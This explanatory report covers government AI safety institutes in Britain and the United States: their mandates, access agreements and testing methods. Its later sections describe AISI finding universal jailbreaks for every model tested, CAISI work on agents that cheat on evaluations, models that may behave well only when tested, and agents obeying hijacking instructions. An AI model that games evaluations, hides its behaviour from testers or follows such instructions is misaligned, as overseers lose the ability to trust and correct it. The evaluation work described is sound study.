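# AI safety institutes and voluntary government testing of frontier AI

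## What an AI safety institute is and how its mandate has changed

An AI safety institute is a government technical body that tests the most capable AI models and studies their risks. Britain founded the first in November 2023, the United States followed, and about ten governments had joined an international network of such bodies by the end of 2024. The institutes test models by agreement with developers and have no power to approve or forbid a model. A developer lets the institute's staff examine a model, often before its public release, and the staff report their findings to the developer and their own government.

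Neither Britain nor the United States requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing an AI model, as companies must before selling a new medicine. If an institute finds a fault, the developer can fix it, delay the release or go ahead anyway. techUK (2024), the trade association of the British technology industry, described the tests by AISI, the British institute, as early warnings of harm and said the decision to release was left to the developer.

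The limits of this arrangement are clearest when a released model does harm. In a Commons debate on 20 May 2026, transcribed by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's analysis of models before release had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She added that even Steve Bannon now wanted compulsory vetting. Her complaint about the system is fair, but AISI had no power to block Grok's release, whatever its staff might have found. By October, Taylor (2026) was asking in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

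A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, the kind used in products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its abilities emerge from training on enormous quantities of data instead of being programmed individually, so its developer has to test it afterwards to find out what it can do. Pre-deployment evaluation means doing some of this testing before release. The timing matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

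### The case for testing by governments

Much of the argument for AI safety institutes was published before any existed. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic wanted governments to measure AI systems themselves, and to do so repeatedly. Companies were deploying facial recognition and video-faking tools faster than officials could understand them, and governments learned about AI mostly by convening experts, which was slow and haphazard. NIST, the US federal standards agency, had set a precedent in 2019 when it tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that their accuracy varied significantly between demographic groups.

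They also wanted governments to do the core of the work in-house, so that some public servants would come to know the technology well. They predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would fund measurement schemes that suited their own commercial interests. However, a footnote in the proposal limits governments to what is commercially available and to the information an ordinary customer could expect, so a government would discover a dangerous ability at the same time as everyone else.

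Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, argued for checking models for dangerous abilities earlier, before release and preferably during training too. They reasoned that training gives models abilities that their developers neither intended nor foresaw, and that some future ability could contribute to extreme harm, which they put at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Whittlestone and Clark.

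They distinguish two kinds of evaluation. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do certain things, such as break into computer systems, help someone acquire a weapon, manipulate people or spread copies of itself. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. As a rule of thumb, they treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developer did not intend.

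Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that testing has limits. Testers cannot anticipate every way a model could cause harm. They can also miss abilities a model already has. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Good results can also give people false confidence and lead them to release a risky model.

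Beyond testing, they also asked policymakers for compulsory outside audits of highly capable models and for regulation making clear that a model posing extreme risks should not be deployed. So the paper that comes closest to a blueprint for the institutes describes something stronger than what governments built. More recently, *The Closing Window* (2026) has called for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles as a minimum. It argues that a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

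### Britain's Taskforce becomes an institute

The British government committed an initial £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. In June it named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of the annual *State of AI* report, as chair. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, and he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models. Leading AI companies had promised the Taskforce "early or priority access" to their models.

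When Hogarth arrived, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience in the field. After eleven weeks the taskforce, by then renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, reported that its researchers had over 50 years of experience between them (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Hogarth justified the hiring by arguing that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, since otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". In his second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, at the end of October 2023, he put the combined experience at 150 years and the number of partner organisations at 11.

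The deadline for this rush was the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. At that point the government made the Taskforce's research team permanent as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that its mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected ...". AISI would evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public.

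Ministers gave two main reasons why a state should do this. Most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and no outsider could verify the results. Tests that touch on national security also require very sensitive knowledge, which only governments hold.

The same document states that AISI "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would take no responsibility for a decision to release. Its evaluations would be neither pass/fail tests nor conditions of deployment. These limits make AISI weaker in one sense, but they probably also made cooperation easier, since a company that lets AISI test its models does not risk an official refusal. The company also gets no official approval to show its customers.

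### The American route

The US institute grew out of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Among other things, the order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety test results. This legal duty to report had no British equivalent, but it fell well short of licensing. The order also gave NIST tasks on AI testing and guidelines, and the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, created the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) within NIST to do much of that work.

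NIST was a natural place to put the institute because of its record with facial recognition, but the choice also limited the institute, since companies follow NIST's standards voluntarily. NIST assembled a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups around the institute to help develop guidelines and measurements. The EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page, puts the consortium's membership at more than 280 organisations, including major AI developers.

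President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the compulsory reporting it had required. The institute and its voluntary testing continued, because the Commerce Department had set up the institute and could keep it.

### New names and altered task lists

Britain was the first to rename its institute. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* narrowed the institute's remit, saying it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks remained central. The institute also took on crime, with a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office on matters such as fraud and AI-made images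 of child sexual abuse.

Ten days later, in a statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) kept one more subject on the list, the possibility that danger comes "from the models themselves" and not just from people misusing them. He also promised that AISI would test both open and closed models, wherever they came from.

On 3 June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed US AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (CDO Magazine, *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). In the same statement, he promised that AI systems would remain secure to national security standards. The language seems somewhat contradictory, as Carvao (2025) found.

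SSTI, an American organisation that follows science and technology policy, reproduced the task list that came with the new name. The centre was to be industry's main point of contact in the federal government, help companies develop voluntary standards, and sign voluntary agreements with developers. It would also run unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

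Other tasks on the list have little to do with safety as US AISI had used the word. The centre would compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign systems, and look for backdoors and malign foreign influence in them. It would also represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The list does not mention bias or wider social harms. It also omits loss of control, meaning a model that escapes human direction, although the words "such as" before the examples mean it could still be included.

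The third renaming resulted from Trump's 2026 order that the federal government call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's scramble to comply, and *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts thought the term more aspirational than accurate. The federal government now uses the term for AI of any kind, although in technical writing superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field.

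By 30 September 2026, NIST had renamed its long-standing topic page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017). By mid-October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly identical to the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### Whether "security" narrowed the work

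Critics took the British change to be a real move away from safety. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) made this charge in its headline. AI Now, a research institute critical of the large AI companies, saw the partnership with the Defence Ministry's laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. Kyle maintained that the work would not change and that the new name matched what AISI had always done.

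The early record gives Kyle considerable support. The Taskforce's first advisory board included the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser, and the founding document covered both safety and security. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) is therefore also mistaken in interpreting the new name as a sign that the mandate had broadened to cover both.

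However, "always" is wrong about bias, because the founding document made societal impacts one of four priorities for early evaluations and specifically listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The Taskforce had also brought in a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to help develop social evaluations. It is less clear how much testing for bias AISI ever did, so ministers may have cut planned work more than work already under way.

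The AI Security Institute's later work is consistent with a mandate that narrowed on societal impacts but changed little elsewhere. In October 2026 its website still listed alignment, control and safeguards among its research subjects. It also featured a large study, published in *Science*, of how chatbots persuade people. The founding document had placed persuasion partly under societal impacts, so the institute had not dropped that area entirely.

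AISI's grants follow the same pattern. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme offering up to £200,000 per project for work on preventing misuse and protecting critical systems. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control and acting as intended. The project opened with £15 million, three times the size of the Challenge Fund, and its subject is about as far from policing as any in AISI's remit.

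The label theory is weaker for the American body. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the 2025 change as a continuation of the core mission under a new name. That is right about the testing, since CAISI published research on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which is as much an alignment problem as a security one. On 24 November 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, CAISSI asked for public comment on draft practices for measuring uplift, the extra help a person gets from a model with a task such as making a weapon.

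CAISI also assessed a foreign model, GLM-5.2, after the Chinese company Z.ai released it with open weights in June 2026. CAISI must both find faults in American models and defend American companies against foreign rules, and these two jobs can conflict. Defending companies was not part of US AISI's founding purpose. The 2025 change therefore gave the body a different purpose, while almost nothing changed on paper in 2026.

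### Money, staff and place in government

The two bodies differ greatly in size. The £100 million that Britain first committed also covered finding uses for AI in public services and building national AI capabilities, so the amount for testing was smaller. But the government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as AISI could show that it needed the money. The government pledged more in October 2026, as part of the package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives AISI's share as an additional £120 million ($161 million).

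US AISI began with about $10 million, according to the EA Crux Project. Britain's additional funding alone is about sixteen times that, although it may be spread over several years.

AISI had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026 counts over 100 technical staff and more than 30 advanced models tested. NIST's page on CAISI gives neither a budget nor a headcount. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)* lists six technical teams in April 2026, including teams for cyber, chemical and biological risks, and agent security, and reports that the consortium continues under the new name. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that CAISI is a working technical body.

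No act of Parliament or Congress created either AISI or its US counterpart. AISI began as part of a UK government department, and the US body belongs to an agency of the Commerce Department. A minister or president can therefore rename, move or reshape them without a vote, and both governments made some of these changes in 2026.

In July the new British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moves AISI to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reports that the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko worries such a reorganisation takes twelve months, the equivalent of three generations of frontier models. In September Jade Leung was appointed AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the Prime Minister's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr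 Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She co-wrote the 2023 paper on extreme risks while at OpenAI and later became AISI's chief technology officer.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to move three senior officials from CAISSI, the US centre, to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier.

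## How institutes get access to unreleased models

An institute can test an open-weight model without asking the developer. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and nobody outside the company can use it before release. To test it then, an institute needs an access agreement, a voluntary memorandum under which the developer gives the institute's staff access to the model.

### What each side hands over

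The developer first has to decide which version of the model to share. A model close to release normally has safeguards against helping with harmful requests, and these get in the way of some tests. If a tester asks for working malware and the model refuses, the tester learns that the safeguards held, but not whether the model could have written the malware. That ability matters because users regularly find ways around safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Similarly, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, its staff test for cyber misuse with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet. Testers also need the ordinary version to find out how well the safeguards work.

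The staff then test the model, generally through the developer's servers and without receiving a copy of its parameters. Neither government has set a public minimum length for this access.

In return, the developer learns about faults while it can still fix them. It also gets help from people with security clearances. The CAISI agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the US government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. In Britain, AISI's pre-deployment evaluations have found dozens of vulnerabilities, as Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), a largely sympathetic critique of the institute.

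Institutes and developers keep much of their exchange confidential. Developers want to protect their trade secrets and launch plans, and both sides have reason to hide working methods for defeating safeguards. NIST announced its latest agreements without publishing their text, so outsiders cannot tell what a company has to hand over or what happens if it is late.

### From promises to agreements

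The first commitments were vague. In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded leading developers to promise to test the safety and security of their systems before public release, according to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). That promise did not commit them to let a government do the testing. Companies came closer to that in June, when they offered Britain's Taskforce "early or priority access", and at the Bletchley summit in November Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and companies would work together on testing new models before release.

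In April 2024 Politico reported that, of the leading developers, only Google DeepMind had given AISI some form of access before release. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Critics concluded that the other companies had broken their word. This is hard to judge, because "early or priority access" does not clearly mean access before release, and no company had published a commitment with dates or named models.

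The American agreements were more specific. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum giving US AISI access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to give the companies feedback jointly with its British counterpart. The agreements continued after the change of president. In May 2026 a spokesperson told Axios that they were ongoing and reflected "updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). CAISI had renegotiated them to match the Commerce Secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan.

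On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced unreleased models. The agreements' stated purposes now include understanding the state of international AI competition, which goes well beyond checking a model for dangers.

Britain has signed broader memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). They cover AISI's work as well as matters such as AI in public services, and the OpenAI memorandum states that it is not legally binding.

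### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the White House began work on an order about such models. The May draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some officials wanted to make access compulsory. David Sacks, who had left the White House but still advised it, secured a voluntary scheme with a 30-day limit, according to a source in Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

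Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under the text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the scheme works as follows:

- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the development of a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations.
- They set a threshold on it. A model that meets the threshold is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials.
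- A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

In the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, so the public may wait considerably longer. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) instead describes them as the month before public release. The order also rules out using this section of the order to create any compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models.

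CAISI is the government body with the most experience of testing models, but it has only a small advisory role in this scheme, which security agencies run. The lead agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, among other officials. The May draft did not include the Commerce Secretary in that requirement.

The order set a 60-day deadline for the detailed framework. On 3 August a White House official announced that it was final but did not explain what agencies would measure or how they would report results (Courtney Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and whether it stopped developers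 from sharing them with foreign governments. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). The framework cannot provide access to all models because it excludes open ones, including advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

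### Who checks the NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is poor, no outsider has the position and expertise to catch the error. This objection is mostly right, although the order gives other departments a role in building the benchmark. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The extra step would take up some of a window that is only 30 days long.

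Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable but objects to the secrecy. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), she argues that a developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will want to review it. Earlier rules made this fairly easy because they were based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's is 10²⁵. But the number of operations is a crude guide to danger. Developers can structure training to stay below the threshold, better algorithms achieve more with the same computation, and additional training that takes little computation can greatly change what a finished model can do. Testing for hacking ability is closer to what officials care about, but a developer cannot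 tell where the threshold is.

She also wants a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why. The order does not specify when the 30 days begin or what happens when they run out.

### The export-control order on Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, the version open to the public. The controls barred foreigners from using Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. According to De Mooy, the shutdown lasted nineteen days.

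The order had little in common with an institute's evaluation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it arbitrary. It was apparently triggered by a report from Amazon that someone had bypassed the model's safeguards, rather than by a formal test against an agreed threshold. It came after release, when customers already relied on the models, and it used export law in a way that law was not designed for.

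The next case looked more voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no company could treat such a request as optional. In a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied this, saying the government does not approve releases. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that officials had begun deciding which organisations got early access.

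The White House's position has some legal support. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, explains that a president cannot create a licensing system without an existing statutory power or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. However, the export-control order shows that an existing power can keep a model off the market for weeks. A company deciding whether to "volunteer" will consider that, so the centre's description seems fair for the most powerful American models, even though no licensing system exists.

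### How Britain lost access and got it back

*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 9 September 2026) reports that Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing of one of its models for the first time. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access.

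On 22 September, Trump met Prime Minister Burnham at the United Nations in New York. The same day, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in a second article, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that AISI would not get to test these models either.

Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. A senior official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).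 AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model.

The security argument has some merit. A model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before those flaws are fixed, and each additional group with access adds some risk of a leak. The sequence also resembles the one in Executive Order 14409, in which the US government goes first and trusted partners follow. But it is hard to see why a close ally's testers should wait when American companies already had Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had also included AISI in earlier tests, which fits poorly with the claim of a standing policy unless officials had finished their own review in time on those occasions.

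How much AISI lost depended on the model. The institute can use a model on general sale like any other customer, but only with the safeguards on and too late to influence the release. It could not use Mythos 5.1 even as a customer.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which carried Reuters' account, described this as a sign of a softer line on international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Anthropic's models the gap was at least a month, because the company had already held back Mythos 5.1 by 9 September.

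### Can a voluntary system last?

Critics of voluntary access say that whoever grants it can withdraw it. The September episode supports them, and in one respect it was worse than they had feared, because the pressure came from a third party. Neither AISI's agreements with the companies nor Britain's good relations with them protected the institute against a request from Washington.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues for keeping the system voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have shared models since 2024 without any new law, and the institute endorses a proposal for labs to give CAISI markedly more capable models a few weeks before release. It warns that even a well-meant legal choke point would become a political tool for later administrations. The left-leaning Center for American Progress fears the same abuse but thinks it is already possible, because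 the current system has no published rules and no clear way to take a dispute to court. The record of more than 40 evaluations shows that companies cooperate under voluntary agreements, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do if a test threatened an important launch.

Institutes also risk capture, in which a public body comes to serve the firms it is supposed to examine. An institute that embarrasses a developer may get less access next time. Staff move between the two sides as well. Jade Leung, now AISI's vice-chair, had worked at OpenAI, as had Paul Christiano, who became US AISI's head of AI safety in 2024.

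The main reply is that few people outside the companies know how to test these models, so an institute without former company staff would be independent but of little use. AISI is also publicly funded, and its staff accept lower salaries than the private sector offers. There is no clear public evidence that an institute has softened a finding to keep its access, but confidentiality would make this hard to detect. The most visible interference so far has come from politicians. Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, became director of CAISI in 2026 and left after four days, reportedly under pressure. His departure may have reduced one company's influence, but it did little to make CAISI more independent.

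### Proposals to change the law

Two bills from 2024 would have made the US body permanent and left testing voluntary. The Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House would each have set up a centre at NIST by statute, so that a Commerce Secretary could not simply close it. Both got through committee but lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

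The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. It has not become law.

Several proposals followed in 2026, but none had become law by August. De Mooy describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as requiring transparency, independent audits and security testing of frontier systems. This would force developers to open their models to examination, though the independent auditor need not be a government institute. She describes the AI Incident Reporting Act as covering what the Commerce Department must tell Congress after a serious incident, so it would not give testers access to unreleased models or secure CAISI's future. The Center for American Progress also names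 the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to govern frontier models.

The administration has added more voluntary commitments. In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 9 October, his AI task force went further and said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Neither step requires companies to hand over unreleased models.

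In Britain, Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said in November 2024 that a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. That would compel access and make the institute more permanent. Two years later, AISI still had no power to demand access to a model.

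Such a law would have helped in the 2024 dispute, when the companies themselves were slow to share, but it would have helped less in September 2026. Britain could have made access a condition of selling a model to British customers, but OpenAI and Anthropic would then have faced opposite instructions from Britain and from a government that had recently taken Anthropic's best models off the market. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should instead depend less on early access, by supporting British firms that test AI and doing more research of its own.

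## How models are tested and what becomes of the results

Institutes test models mainly for dangers that could be severe and that governments know something about. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 brings together two years of results from more than 30 models. It covers cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the skills a model would need to escape human control, as well as social effects such as political persuasion.

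### Questions, long tasks and agents

The cheapest way to test a model is to ask it questions. AISI wrote two private sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on matters such as experiment design and laboratory technique. For comparison, it put the same questions to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biologists in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored about 61% in biology, 60% higher than the biologists' 38%.

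AISI also sets longer tasks, because a model that can answer questions may still be unable to help with an experiment. A model must write a complete laboratory protocol, which other AI models grade out of ten. A score below five means an essential component is missing. AISI checked some of these grades by trying the protocols in a laboratory. Models began to write workable protocols in late 2024.

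AISI also measured uplift and found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with a group using only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If one in five people succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean that a little over half succeeded with the model, which is less than three times the success rate. This result is for writing a protocol, which is easier than carrying it out.

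In cyber tests the model works as an agent, meaning it can use tools and take many steps without help. The basic exercise is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the agent has to exploit a weakness in a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. AISI grades these challenges by the experience a human would need. In late 2023 models solved fewer than 9% of the apprentice-level challenges. Two years later the best solved half, and one had solved some challenges that usually require more than ten years of human experience. A cyber range is harder, because the agent has to chain many such steps across a simulated network.

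### How Inspect builds a test

AISI released its testing software as open source in April 2024. AISI's *Inspect* lets anyone build an evaluation from three parts, which AISI defines as follows:

- The dataset is a table of samples. Each has an input, which is the question or task, and usually a target, which is the ideal answer or guidance for grading.
- The solver gets an answer from the model. It can make a single request or run a full agent over many turns.
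- The scorer compares the answer with the target.

One of AISI's examples tests whether a model gives good security advice. The input is a question about how to store passwords for a login system, and the target is a strong hashing algorithm with salt, such as Argon2 or bcrypt. Hashing scrambles a password in a way that is hard to reverse, and salt is random data added to it beforehand. The solver prompts the model to answer concisely as a security expert. Correct answers can be worded in many ways, so requiring an exact match would mark some of them wrong. The scorer therefore uses a model to judge whether the answer agrees with the target.

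A hacking test has the same structure, but the solver is an agent with tools and the scorer only checks whether the agent found the flag. This makes the grading more reliable than in biology, where a grading model can make mistakes.

AISI normally runs each task ten times per model and averages the success rates across tasks. It calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of tasks. A test with only a few tasks therefore gives a rough estimate, even if AISI repeats each one many times.

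### Trying to break the safeguards

To test safeguards, AISI's staff pose as attackers and look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. By December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system it had tested.

AISI therefore measures how long an expert needs to break a model's safeguards, since a pass-or-fail result would be uninformative. For two leading models released six months apart, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. This is progress, but biological misuse is one of the best-defended subjects, and basic attacks still worked on other models released around the same time. AISI also found almost no correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The strength of safeguards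 seems to depend mostly on how much work the developer puts into them.

The staff report their findings to the developer but publish much less. In its 2025 report, AISI withheld details of its most sensitive tasks and did not name the models, so customers could not tell which developer's safeguards had lasted 10 minutes.

### The joint British and American tests

According to AISI, the British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research, model access and staff. They published two joint pre-deployment evaluations that year, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and one of OpenAI's o1 in December.

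Both tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the first also covered safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and compared each model with earlier ones. In the American hacking test, a set of 40 public challenges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.5% and o1 solved 45%, while the best comparison model solved 35% both times. Claude therefore solved one fewer challenge than the best comparison model. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

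### Later results

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete a year earlier. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

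Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often it would succeed. The result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 completed runs, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes at an estimated cost of $50. A setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was defending the network.

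CAISI's best-known published assessments are of Chinese models. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their tasks. These results are useful to anyone considering the model, but CAISI also has the job of promoting American AI, so it would be good for another evaluator to check them.

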